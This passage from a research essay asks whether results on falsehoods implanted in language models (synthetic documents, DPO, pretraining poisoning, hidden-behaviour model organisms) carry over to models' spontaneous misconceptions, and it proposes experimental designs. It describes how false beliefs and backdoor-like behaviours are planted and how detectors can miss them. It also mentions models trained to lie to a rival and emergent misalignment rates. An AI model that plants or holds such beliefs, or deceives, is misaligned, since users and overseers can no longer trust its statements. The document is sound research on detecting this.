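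Six of the seven training methods take a finished model and train it further on synthetic documents, on example answers or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, "integrated" method puts the behaviour into the model's normal training. OLMo's developers have published its full training data, so the researchers could repeat its original DPO stage with a small share of the examples altered or added. For the cake facts, these made up about 2.4% of some 378,000 preference pairs, and the two answers in each added pair differed in a single fact. Of the seven methods, this one is closest to what happens when a falsehood slips into a developer's own training data.

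They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the models within each family showed the behaviour about equally often. The OLMo cake models gave a false tip in 23–31% of their answers to relevant questions, compared with 3% before training. The models trained on synthetic documents were at the lower end of that range.

The models behaved similarly but differed widely in how easy they were to read. One of the tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second model then guessed the hidden behaviour from those descriptions. The integrated models were among the hardest to read with the oracle in every family, and were also among the hardest to read through steering.

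Another 96 models learned by *distillation*, which means training a "student" on answers written by a "teacher". The teacher was usually one of the organisms, and the student always started from the other base model. Guesses made with the oracle were right 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for students of trained teachers. The rate was 6.0% for students whose teachers had learned through DPO after their normal training, compared with 10.8% for the integrated models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student avoids the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data because it sees the behaviour only within a teacher's ordinary answers.

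Developers also train models on other models' answers. If those answers contained false cake tips that nobody had noticed, the student model's resulting errors would be spontaneous and probably harder to detect than the teacher's. A detection method tested only on directly fine-tuned models could therefore look more reliable than it would be on these errors.

The cake family was generally hard to read, so most of the evidence comes from the food preference and submarine families. However, the logit lens shows one clear contrast among the OLMo cake models. The table gives the average share of probability the lens assigned to words relevant to the cake facts, at the best of three layers.

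| How the model learned the false cake facts | Without unrelated data | With unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Example answers | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| DPO on the finished model | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| DPO within normal training | Not applicable | 0.2% |

Scores well below 1% could easily be noise, so the order of the last three methods means little. But synthetic documents, the usual way to implant a false belief, left a trace about ten times as strong as any other method. The models trained on them did not state the false facts more often than the other models did, so stronger behaviour can't explain the stronger trace.

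Adding unrelated data barely reduced that trace. Across all the OLMo organisms, mixing made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and about as accurate in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reduced the trace much more consistently. Some of that reduction may have come from weaker beliefs, which Szablewski and colleagues' matching was designed to rule out. Weaker beliefs can't be the full explanation, because belief fell only a little in two of Minder and colleagues' three models. The amount of training also differed. The OLMo cake models in the table saw at most 1,440 samples when trained on synthetic documents, so there may have been less overfitting for the web text to prevent.

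Mixing is still worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic falsehood. Slocum and colleagues didn't use it when they tested their adversarial probe. Without mixing, the topic's greater prominence could have made a real conflict with earlier knowledge easier to detect. If so, the probe would detect fewer false claims in a model trained on mixed data.

The *Lottery* results come from models with about a billion parameters, and the ranking of training methods often changed between the two base models. The integrated method also covers only the preference-training stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviour learned earlier to be harder to detect, because later training would mix it more thoroughly with everything else. They have not tested this, but it would apply to misconceptions, which form in pretraining, the earliest stage.

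### When damage hides the trace

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether the intended behaviour appears. They propose measuring five things:

- how often the model shows the behaviour when it should, and how often when it shouldn't;
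- general knowledge, using the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU;
- the quality of ordinary conversation, using the benchmark MT-Bench;
- whether another model can tell its written reasoning from the original model's;
- whether its activations on unrelated text reveal the training topic, using Minder and colleagues' method.

Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original by these measures. Its success correlated with MMLU scores (0.76), MT-Bench scores (0.61) and the naturalness of the written reasoning (0.58). At first sight, this conflicts with the *Lottery* result that more realistic training often makes behaviour harder to read.

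The two studies use different ideas of realism. Szablewski and colleagues vary how the behaviour enters the model, while Wang, Bau and Wallace measure what else the training has changed. A finished model can learn a falsehood from brief, narrow DPO and keep nearly all its general abilities. Such a model would be realistic in the second sense but not the first. How hard integrated models were to read also depended on the tool. The difficulty was clearest with activation oracles and steering, but with the logit lens the integrated Italian-food model was the easiest of its family to read.

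The correlation may mean that damage adds noise to the activations and drowns out relevant words, but it does not establish this, since the 19 models differ in many other ways and cover three unrelated behaviours. In new experiments, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B to show demographic biases when answering medical questions. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), whereas models with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Both results used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens.

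Damage from fine-tuning could therefore distort a study of falsehoods in two ways. First, a researcher might conclude that a false belief is well hidden when the model's activations are merely disordered. Second, if fine-tuning on false claims lowers general knowledge, some of the new errors would probably have appeared after equally damaging training on true claims. Attributing them all to the false content would overstate how much one falsehood leads to others.

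Wang, Bau and Wallace make three recommendations. The first is to prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model. On their medical models, the difference was largest in medical accuracy. The second is to move the weights part of the way back towards the original model after training:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

With an adapter, this scales the adapter's effect by q. In one model with an age bias, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as at full strength but fell below the required level at q = 0.6. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's level.

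They did not try this on implanted beliefs. The model tends to answer 350°F with its original weights and 450°F with the trained ones, so a compromise between the two sets of weights might produce a model that gives both answers. A detector might then pick up the conflict between those answers, which may not be present in a settled misconception.

Their third recommendation is not to mix in conversational data by default, which seems to contradict Minder and colleagues' advice to add as much unrelated data as possible. In all six comparisons, mixing made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. A detector that compared answers from the two models could learn to recognise the lists.

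But the medical models had learned from multiple-choice answers, and their activations revealed almost nothing about the training topic even without mixing, so mixing had little trace to remove. Wang, Bau and Wallace did find a clear trace in the *Lottery* cake models trained on synthetic documents. Another difference is that Minder and colleagues had added general web text rather than conversations. Their advice still seems the better starting point for implanted beliefs, provided researchers then check both the belief and the trace.

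### Bugs and missing behaviour

Some artefacts come from mistakes in the training data. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, included some that invented messages from the user because of a formatting error in their training data. The team retrained the models, and the three they checked no longer invented messages and kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on tests of following instructions. They still occasionally produced inappropriate content in unrelated contexts, which the team attributed to narrow fine-tuning of a fairly small model. If the formatting error had gone unnoticed, a researcher could have mistaken the invented messages for a new kind of hallucination.

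A model organism may also fail to show the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of 13 models from *AuditBench* against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and the lower end of the confidence interval put it at least 20 percentage points above an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 models passed.

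A detector has little to find in a model that rarely shows the behaviour it was trained to show, so its score understates how good it is, whereas salience inflates the score. A mediocre score on induced falsehoods could therefore come from a good detector tested on model organisms that rarely show the behaviour, or from a poor detector helped by a prominent training topic.

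## Which experiments would show that a finding carries over?

Researchers who want to learn about spontaneous falsehoods from results on induced ones need experiments in which the two differ in origin and in as little else as possible. Five designs would come close.

| Design | What researchers would compare | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer matrix | Detectors fitted to each kind of falsehood and tested on every other kind | Partly carried out, but not with induced and spontaneous falsehoods in one matrix |
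| Paired models | A claim that one model makes spontaneously and its sibling makes after fine-tuning | Proposal |
| Planting at several stages | The same false documents in pretraining, mid-training or later fine-tuning | Partly carried out |
| Steering across kinds | The effect on one kind of a direction found in another | Partly carried out, among spontaneous errors |
| Registered predictions | Forecasts made from induced cases and later measurements of spontaneous ones | Proposal |

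### A matrix of detectors and falsehoods

To build the matrix, researchers would use fine-tuning to implant some false beliefs in an open model, and would also collect the model's own misconceptions and guesses. All the activations should come from the fine-tuned model, so they would keep only the misconceptions and guesses that remain after fine-tuning. They would pair each false statement with a true one that has the same topic and sentence form and to which the model assigns about the same probability. They would then fit a detector to each kind of falsehood and test each detector on new examples of every kind.

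Matching falsehoods on the model's confidence is important because detectors often rely on it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause consistent, highly confident errors that standard detectors miss. A detector fitted to hesitant guesses might fail on misconceptions only because the model is more confident in them.

Raw AUROC is hard to compare across the matrix because some kinds of falsehood are harder to detect than others. A better measure is the share of above-chance performance that a detector retains:

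retention = (transfer − 0.5) / (within − 0.5)

Here "transfer" is the AUROC of a detector fitted to kind A and tested on kind B, and "within" is the AUROC of a detector fitted to B and tested on new examples of B. A score of 100% means that the detector fitted to A works as well on B as the one fitted to B. A score of zero means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it tends to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

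The numbers in this matrix are invented. Retention is in brackets.

| Detector fitted to | Implanted beliefs | Misconceptions | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted beliefs | 0.90 | 0.74 (80%) | 0.54 (11%) |
| Misconceptions | 0.82 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.56 (17%) |
| Guesses | 0.56 (15%) | 0.53 (10%) | 0.85 |

The detector for implanted beliefs scores 0.90 on those beliefs and 0.74 on misconceptions. That drop overstates the failure to carry over, because even a detector fitted to misconceptions scores only 0.80 on them. Measured above the chance score of 0.50, the first detector retains 80% of the fitted detector's performance (0.24/0.30). On guesses, it retains only 11% (0.04/0.35). Pooling misconceptions and guesses as "spontaneous falsehoods" would hide this difference.

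Results from *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) show why the denominator should come from the kind being tested. A detector fitted to the question set NQ-Open scored 0.702 on that set and 0.809 on the biomedical set BioASQ. A detector fitted to BioASQ itself scored 0.969 there, so retention was 66%. Dividing by the NQ-Open detector's score on its own set would give 153%, mainly because errors on BioASQ are easier to detect. Retention can legitimately exceed 100% when a detector from another set does better than the set's own, as when a detector fitted to TriviaQA scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly above the NQ-Open detector's 0.702.

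Retention becomes unstable when the within-kind score is close to chance. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, the detector for errors about vulnerable code in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.542 on its own domain, only 0.042 above chance. Because retention is calculated by dividing by that margin, a change of 0.02 in a transfer score would change retention by 48 percentage points.

Their averages over all six domains were 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a retention of about 22%, even though every error was spontaneous. A fair matrix therefore needs a second set of misconceptions, on different topics, as a baseline. If a detector fitted to misconceptions about food retained only 25% on misconceptions about history, a retention of 20% on implanted beliefs about history would be little evidence against transfer.

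It would be evidence for transfer if a detector for implanted beliefs kept about as much of its performance on misconceptions, and vice versa, as a detector for one set of misconceptions keeps on another set. If each detector worked well on its own kind of falsehood but kept far less of its performance on the other kind, that would be evidence against transfer.

### False transfer and hidden transfer

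Topic differences alone could produce the 80% in the invented matrix. Suppose 90% of the implanted falsehoods and 10% of the true statements used with them are about food. A detector that responds only to food would have an AUROC of 0.90, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. If 70% of the misconceptions and 22% of their true counterparts are about food, the same detector would score 0.74 on misconceptions. It would match the table without detecting anything about truth. If food were equally common among the true and false statements, the detector's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

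Training on implanted claims can also change the probability a model assigns to other statements on the same topic. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a late stage of pretraining on 50 billion tokens. They built 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. For research papers, insertion raised a document's log-probability by 0.0232 per token relative to its partner. But papers that were not inserted also gained 0.0421 per token compared with the original run, presumably because the model had seen more text of that type. Researchers who implant claims about cakes should therefore also test statements about cakes that they did not implant.

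A rotated truth direction can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose researchers fit a detector to spontaneous falsehoods in the original model and test it on induced ones in the fine-tuned model, where the truth direction has turned by an angle θ. If activations are normally distributed and vary equally in every direction, the detector's new score is

AUROC = Φ(z cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(z) is the original AUROC. For an original AUROC of 0.90, z is 1.28. A turn of 55°, about what Sturgeon and colleagues found after emergent misalignment, lowers the score to 0.77 and retention to 67%. A turn of 80° lowers them to 0.59 and 22%. The fine-tuned model could represent both kinds of falsehood identically and still produce these results.

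Researchers can check for this by running the old detector on the same spontaneous falsehoods after fine-tuning. If its score falls as much as it does on the induced ones, the rotation explains the loss. They can also fit a new detector to the fine-tuned model, but this carries its own risk.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the risk with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those trials might track either. In one model trained by reward to play the game, such a probe scored 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted to both types of trial scored 1.000. The first probe was ranking the rival trials in reverse, so the model had not lost the true answer. In another model, a probe fitted afresh for one version of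 the prompt and a probe carried over from a different version were both perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986.

Researchers should report results for both the original and the refitted detector. They should also fit detectors to data in which the model's usual answer doesn't predict whether a claim is true, such as a mix of true and false claims, all of which the model rejects.

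Two kinds of falsehood may still share a truth direction even if a probe fitted to one does poorly on the other. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes fitted to ordinary truths failed on sycophantic lies and vice versa, but one probe fitted to all the types of data at once worked well on each. But a joint probe can do this by adding up several separate directions, so a stricter test would be to fit it to every kind but one and try it on the kind left out.

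### Teaching one model its sibling's mistake

Researchers could compare the same claim in two closely related models. Suppose model A makes a false claim spontaneously, while model B answers correctly. Researchers would teach B the false claim with SDF, then compare the two models on the same sentence. A matrix, by contrast, compares different claims, and matching can't remove every difference between them.

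The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, has already released three suitable sibling models. They come from versions of the mid-training run that Banaei and colleagues studied, each with the same data in a different order. The three probably disagree on some questions, since models differ in which facts they fail to recall. Researchers would sample each model many times in several wordings and keep only the questions on which one model (A) was consistently wrong and another (B) consistently right. They would then adjust the fine-tuning until B made the false claim about as often as A.

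The experiment would need another copy of B trained on documents presenting the true claim, to control for the effects of fine-tuning itself. Reversing the roles for other claims would also help, so that each model is sometimes the one that errs spontaneously.

The original B is also an important control, because a detector may respond to the text rather than to the model's own state. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that hallucination probes worked almost as well on other models' text, with AUROC typically differing by only 0.02–0.04. A detector that responded only to the text would give the false sentence the same score in every sibling.

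Researchers could compare scores across models on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale, where 0 is the score of an average false statement in each model and 1 is the score of an average true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false sentence scores 0.80 in A, 0.10 in the original B, 0.75 in the version of B taught the falsehood, and 0.15 in the version taught the truth. The spontaneous shift is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the induced shift is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

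Similar shifts across many claims would be evidence that the finding carries over, especially if both models also used the claims in related tasks and defended them equally well. An induced shift that was consistently smaller or larger than the spontaneous one would be evidence against transfer, as would B giving up a claim under challenges that A withstood.

No one has carried out this design, and it would suit obscure facts better than popular myths, because siblings trained on the same text would probably share a common misconception, such as one about cracking knuckles. To get a sibling that answers correctly, researchers would have to remove the myth from its training data, which is much more expensive than using released models.

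### The same documents at different stages of training

Planting the same false documents at different stages of training would test whether timing matters. Researchers would insert the documents in pretraining, in mid-training, or in fine-tuning after the model has become an assistant, and carry out the remaining stages as usual. With three groups of claims and three runs, each group could go into a different stage in each run, so that no stage has only the easy claims. They would also need a matching set of planted true claims and a run without the false documents.

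A falsehood planted in pretraining falls between the two kinds, because someone chose it but the model learns it the same way it learns a misconception.

Planting false claims in pretraining data works, at least for simple claims. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text. Some of this text made false comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models still preferred the planted answers more often than unaltered models did, including on wordings they had not seen. But the planted documents were chats in which an assistant gave the false answer, which is an unusual source for a misconception. The study also measured only which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability,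 which is little evidence of how deeply the model held the claim.

For a fair comparison, researchers need to match the models' belief at the end of training rather than the number of documents used at each stage, because models forget. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned texts, including biographies of made-up people, to appear up to 256 times in pretraining. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout. Researchers therefore also need to spread the pretraining documents evenly, as a common misconception would be.

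Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, offer a way to do this matching. Every 1,000 training steps, they measured the probability a model assigned to certain facts about fictional entities, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the next batch of data. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. The method isn't very precise, but it could also steer a false claim towards a chosen strength.

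They also saved compute by running ten experiments in a single pretraining run, altering 1.8% of the data in total, and detected only negligible interactions between the experiments. A group studying falsehoods could share a run with other groups in this way.

Very small models allow even tighter control. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models with about 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. At first the models learned only which birthplaces, universities and employers were common. When they later began to learn facts about individuals, they also started making confident, wrong predictions about people they had never seen. These errors are spontaneous and arose even though the training text contained nothing false.

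The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of their stored information about the old people, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but not the initial drop. Attention patterns stayed stable, and a simple network without attention showed the same behaviour. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' interference account, though Dang and colleagues found a change in attention in a larger model. Because these tiny models make both spontaneous and side-effect errors, and researchers know every fact in their training data, researchers could use them to compare the two kinds error by error with little compute.

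The nearest thing to the full design comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained an adapter on synthetic documents using the base model, then added it to the finished assistant:

grafted model = finished model + (change learned by the base model)

This grafting approximates mid-training on the documents without repeating the fine-tuning that produces an assistant. They used it to implant five false facts in Qwen3-14B and compared it with ordinary SDF on the finished model. The table gives scores out of 100. "Real versus made-up" is the gap between how real the model considers actual entities, such as companies or drugs, and how real it considers made-up ones. The last column measures how decisively the model prefers one thing over another.

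| Model | Belief in the false facts | General capability | Real versus made-up | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the finished model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because belief is nearly equal in both. Stopping ordinary SDF early still reduced the gap between real and made-up entities by 27 points, compared with about 7 for grafting. Much of the damage therefore comes from when the documents are added during training, rather than from believing the false facts. This could distort studies of hallucination, since a model that mistakes invented names for real ones may well be more likely to answer questions about them.

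Nutter and colleagues also actually mid-trained a model on one set of documents, then fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary examples. The model treated the invented entities in the documents as real, but the probability it gave to unrelated made-up entities being real was only 5 points higher than in a control. That probability was 61% after late SDF and 50% with grafting, so grafting gives only part of the benefit of real mid-training. But these documents described an AI concerned about animal welfare, not false facts about the world, and the later fine-tuning was much lighter than a commercial developer's.

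Szablewski and colleagues planted false cake facts during preference training, after pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares how well image-and-text models can be made to forget real faces and landmarks learned in ordinary training with how well they forget invented ones added by fine-tuning. It argues that the invented facts may be easier to remove because they are relatively isolated. Planting the same facts during pretraining and, separately, after it would show whether the timing matters or only the content.

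If detectors, challenges and remedies gave similar results for claims planted at every stage, once belief was matched, that would be strong evidence that findings transfer from late SDF to misconceptions. A steady change in the results from pretraining to late fine-tuning would be evidence against transfer. If the claims planted in pretraining had disappeared by the end of training, the experiment would be inconclusive.

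### Changing one kind with a direction from another

A detector can work on both kinds of falsehood without showing that they have a common cause. To test for one, researchers could extract a direction from induced falsehoods, then add it to the model's activations or remove it while the model answers questions that it normally gets wrong. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

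h′ = h − (h·v)v

To test whether a direction extracted from induced falsehoods also affects spontaneous ones, researchers would compare its effect with that of a direction extracted from the spontaneous falsehoods. They would also need to test random directions, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control when making a model use analogies. Adding random vectors of the same length left the main score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. A study of falsehoods should also measure fluency, general knowledge and accuracy on questions the model already gets right, since a damaged model may make fewer false claims only because it makes fewer claims.

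Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate of false answers falls by 20 percentage points with the spontaneous direction, 14 with the induced one and 2 with random ones. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the induced direction has (14 − 2)/(20 − 2), or 67%, of the spontaneous direction's effect. A high share would be evidence for transfer, provided the model's general ability stayed intact. If the spontaneous direction worked and the induced one did no better than a random one, that would be evidence against transfer.

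If neither direction works, the experiment is uninformative, and this may happen often. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a direction that detected hallucinations corrected none of them in seven models, at six strengths each. The direction may only have correlated with hallucination, or the steering method may have been poor. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one type of truth steered models better than a general direction did. Steering along the general direction slightly reduced confidence in correct answers. A direction shared by induced and spontaneous falsehoods might therefore help detect them but not correct them.

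Experiments must also measure an outcome that suits the kind of falsehood. In tests for *HACK*, steering prevented up to a third of hallucinations on questions the model knew the answer to, but hardly any when it didn't. Researchers should measure how often the model gives the right answer if the falsehood was a failure of recall, and how often it declines to answer if the falsehood was a guess.

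Researchers have run these experiments on spontaneous errors. To complete the design, they would still need to repeat them with directions taken from implanted beliefs or trained lies.

### Predictions made in advance

These experiments leave researchers many choices, such as the layer, the type of probe and whether to refit it. Jayabahu's scores of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials show how much one such choice can matter. If researchers choose after seeing the results for spontaneous falsehoods, they can probably find one version in which transfer succeeds and another in which it fails.

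They could avoid this by studying induced cases first and publishing numerical predictions before measuring the spontaneous ones. For example, they might use Slocum and colleagues' results to predict that a probe fitted to implanted claims will catch popular myths but miss obscure errors about particular events. They might use Kaplan and colleagues' equation to predict that a model confuses towns more often if their names resemble many other towns' names, even when all the towns are equally common in the training text.

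Another good subject for experiments would be how often the training text associates two things. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a musician linked with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton, perhaps because its training text linked Clapton more strongly with the label. To test this, they trained three models on facts shared by pairs of fictional people, varying how much more often a fact appeared with one person than with the other. The larger the imbalance, the more the models favoured the person who appeared with the fact more often. On the scale used, this preference rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2.

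Tong and colleagues also examined natural errors. Masking a single key phrase in a question strongly changed which answer the model favoured, but this was about equally true of questions it got right and questions it got wrong. In a registered test, researchers could go further by taking a model with public training data, counting how often each label appears with each musician, and using the results from fictional people to predict which real questions the model will get wrong.

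The predictions would have to beat a simple alternative that uses no induced cases, such as predicting more errors about rarer musicians. One measure is

skill = 1 − (error of the predictions / error of the simple alternative)

If the average squared errors were 0.14 and 0.20, skill would be 0.30. A clearly positive value on new questions and in several models would be evidence for transfer. A value near or below zero would be evidence against it, provided the same method could predict new induced cases. Without that check, a failure might only mean that the theory was poor even for induced cases.

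## How much evidence does each kind of generalisation need?

Researchers might generalise five kinds of claim from induced falsehoods to spontaneous ones: that something can happen, that it happens at a given rate, that a detector works, that two falsehoods share a mechanism, or that a remedy helps. A single good experiment on a fine-tuned model can provide most of the evidence needed to show that something can happen, but such experiments alone would not establish how often it happens, however many were run.

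### What can happen, and how often

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against the complaint that they don't generalise. He argued that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. One well-controlled case is enough to show that something can occur. Slocum and colleagues' model defended a false result of the Kansas vote throughout a debate, which shows that a language model can maintain a false claim when challenged, even if other models fail to do so.

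To say that an effect induced in an experiment can also happen spontaneously, researchers need a reason to think that ordinary training can supply the same cause. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, because true but unfamiliar facts caused their model's new errors, and Becker and colleagues found many such facts in ordinary instruction data. These findings support the inference that routine fine-tuning can make a model lose facts, but they do not show that most chatbot errors arise this way.

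A failed attempt to induce a falsehood also doesn't prove that the falsehood can't arise. A reader commenting on Francis Rhys Ward's essay *Three types of model organism* made this point, writing that model organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out.

A rate depends on much more. It is a sum over all the conditions c in which people use models:

rate = Σ P(c) × P(falsehood given c)

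An experiment estimates the second factor for the few conditions the researchers created, but not P(c), how common each condition is in real use. Showing that something can happen requires only one term of the sum to be above zero, while estimating how often it happens requires the value of every term.

Rates measured in model organisms also vary with the training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of 26.8% for models fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for financial data and 27.3% for sports data. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment, the rate depended heavily on how absurd the training answers were. A researcher who repeats the same training on the same model can reasonably expect a similar rate. But these figures can't be used to predict how a chatbot would behave if a little bad medical advice had slipped into its training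 data.

Psychologists have had similar trouble with stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they are anxious about confirming a negative stereotype of their group. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, argues that even if the laboratory effect were large and perfectly replicable, researchers could not tell from it how much of the real gap in test scores stereotype threat explains. The effect also seems to shrink as experiments more closely resemble real high-stakes tests. Inbar recommends starting with observations outside the laboratory, partly because researchers can become unwilling to accept a negative result after hundreds of successful experiments.

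For falsehoods, that would mean checking a representative sample of real answers against the facts. For *HalluPeer*, experts did this with human errors in real peer reviews.

### When a detector's error rate carries over

A detector's score depends partly on how researchers made the models they tested it on. Wang, Bau and Wallace took 80 models, each with a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car, and trained new versions with the same rules using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. An agent then tried to work out each rule using the logit lens. Its accuracy tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most.

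The most direct evidence that a detector works on spontaneous falsehoods comes from testing it on labelled examples of them. If such examples are scarce, researchers may be able to calculate its error rate from laboratory results. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such calculations are valid, a property they call transportability. They observe that researchers tend to list threats to generalisation but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, because explicit assumptions invite criticism.

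In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. The formula takes the Los Angeles result for each age group and weights it by that group's share of New York's population.

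Pearl and Bareinboim developed the method for causal effects, but it also works for statistical findings such as error rates. For a detector, the subtype of falsehood takes the place of age. Suppose a detector gives these invented results.

| Subtype | Share missed in the laboratory | Share of induced test set | Share of spontaneous falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Failure of recall | 40% | 20% | 35% |
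| Guess | 70% | 10% | 60% |

In the laboratory, the detector misses 7 + 8 + 7 = 22% of falsehoods. When the subtypes are weighted by their shares of spontaneous falsehoods, it misses 0.5 + 14 + 42 = 56.5%. The rate rises because spontaneous falsehoods include far more of the guesses the detector usually misses, though it is no worse at any one subtype.

This calculation assumes that, within each subtype, the detector misses the same share of induced and spontaneous falsehoods. Fine-tuning could break that assumption by making the training topic unusually prominent. If this made induced guesses easier to catch, the detector might miss 85% of spontaneous guesses instead of 70%. The true figure would then be 65.5%, and re-weighting would not reveal the mistake.

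Researchers can't adjust for a falsehood's origin, because here every laboratory falsehood is induced and every target falsehood is spontaneous. As *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains, the adjustment can't include a variable that separates the two populations, such as hospital type when results from teaching hospitals are applied to community clinics. Researchers have to show in some other way that origin makes no difference within a subtype.

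Researchers also need to sort falsehoods by subtype, even though the model's confidence would be a more convenient variable. Pearl and Bareinboim show why such a proxy can mislead. If researchers recorded language skills instead of age, New Yorkers and Angelenos with equal skills might differ in age and so respond differently to a treatment. Similarly, confident falsehoods might usually be implanted beliefs when induced but failures of recall when spontaneous.

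Re-weighting fails completely if the two populations share no subtype. Suppose the laboratory set contains only lies and the spontaneous set only guesses. All the weight then falls on the miss rate for guesses, which is undefined (0/0) because the laboratory set contains none. A detector that catches every guess and one that catches none would produce the same laboratory results, so the miss rate on spontaneous falsehoods could be anything from 0% to 100%.

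A laboratory set that includes only some kinds of spontaneous falsehood can give only a range for the overall miss rate. If the set in the table had contained no guesses, researchers could still calculate that missed lies and missed failures of recall make up 14.5% of all spontaneous falsehoods. Missed guesses could add between 0 and 60 percentage points, so the overall miss rate would be between 14.5% and 74.5%.

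*Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses to such gaps. One is to restrict the claim to the subtypes that the populations share. The detector misses about 36% of the falsehoods in those subtypes, but they make up only 40% of the spontaneous falsehoods, so the restricted claim no longer answers the original question. The other is to stop adjusting for subtype, which is safe only if subtype makes little difference. Leaving the subtypes unrecorded doesn't help either, because the gap exists whether or not researchers have measured the variable behind it (*Overlap violations in external validity*, 2024).

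The *HalluPeer* detector was trained on injected errors and caught all 20 natural errors in its test, though it also raised many false alarms. This is enough to infer that such training can produce a detector that catches natural errors in peer reviews. O'Neill and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on errors that they had asked a model to insert, but that result is not enough to justify expecting similar scores on errors that a chatbot makes without being asked to.

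A detector's failure on induced falsehoods can be more informative than its success. Ward describes "worst-case" model organisms, which researchers make harder than the real problem so that a method that works on them should also work in practice. Implanted beliefs, however, are often easier to find than natural ones because they are more prominent. A detector that misses them will probably miss spontaneous misconceptions too, provided the model really holds the implanted beliefs.

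### Shared mechanisms and remedies

Researchers who use animals to study human illness have faced similar questions for decades. In *The validity of animal models of depression*, Willner (1984) assessed 18 models against 15 criteria, five for each of three types of validity. *Face validity* is how closely the model resembles the illness. *Construct validity*, in this setting, is how sound the theory linking them is. *Predictive validity* is how accurate the model's predictions are, especially about which treatments work.

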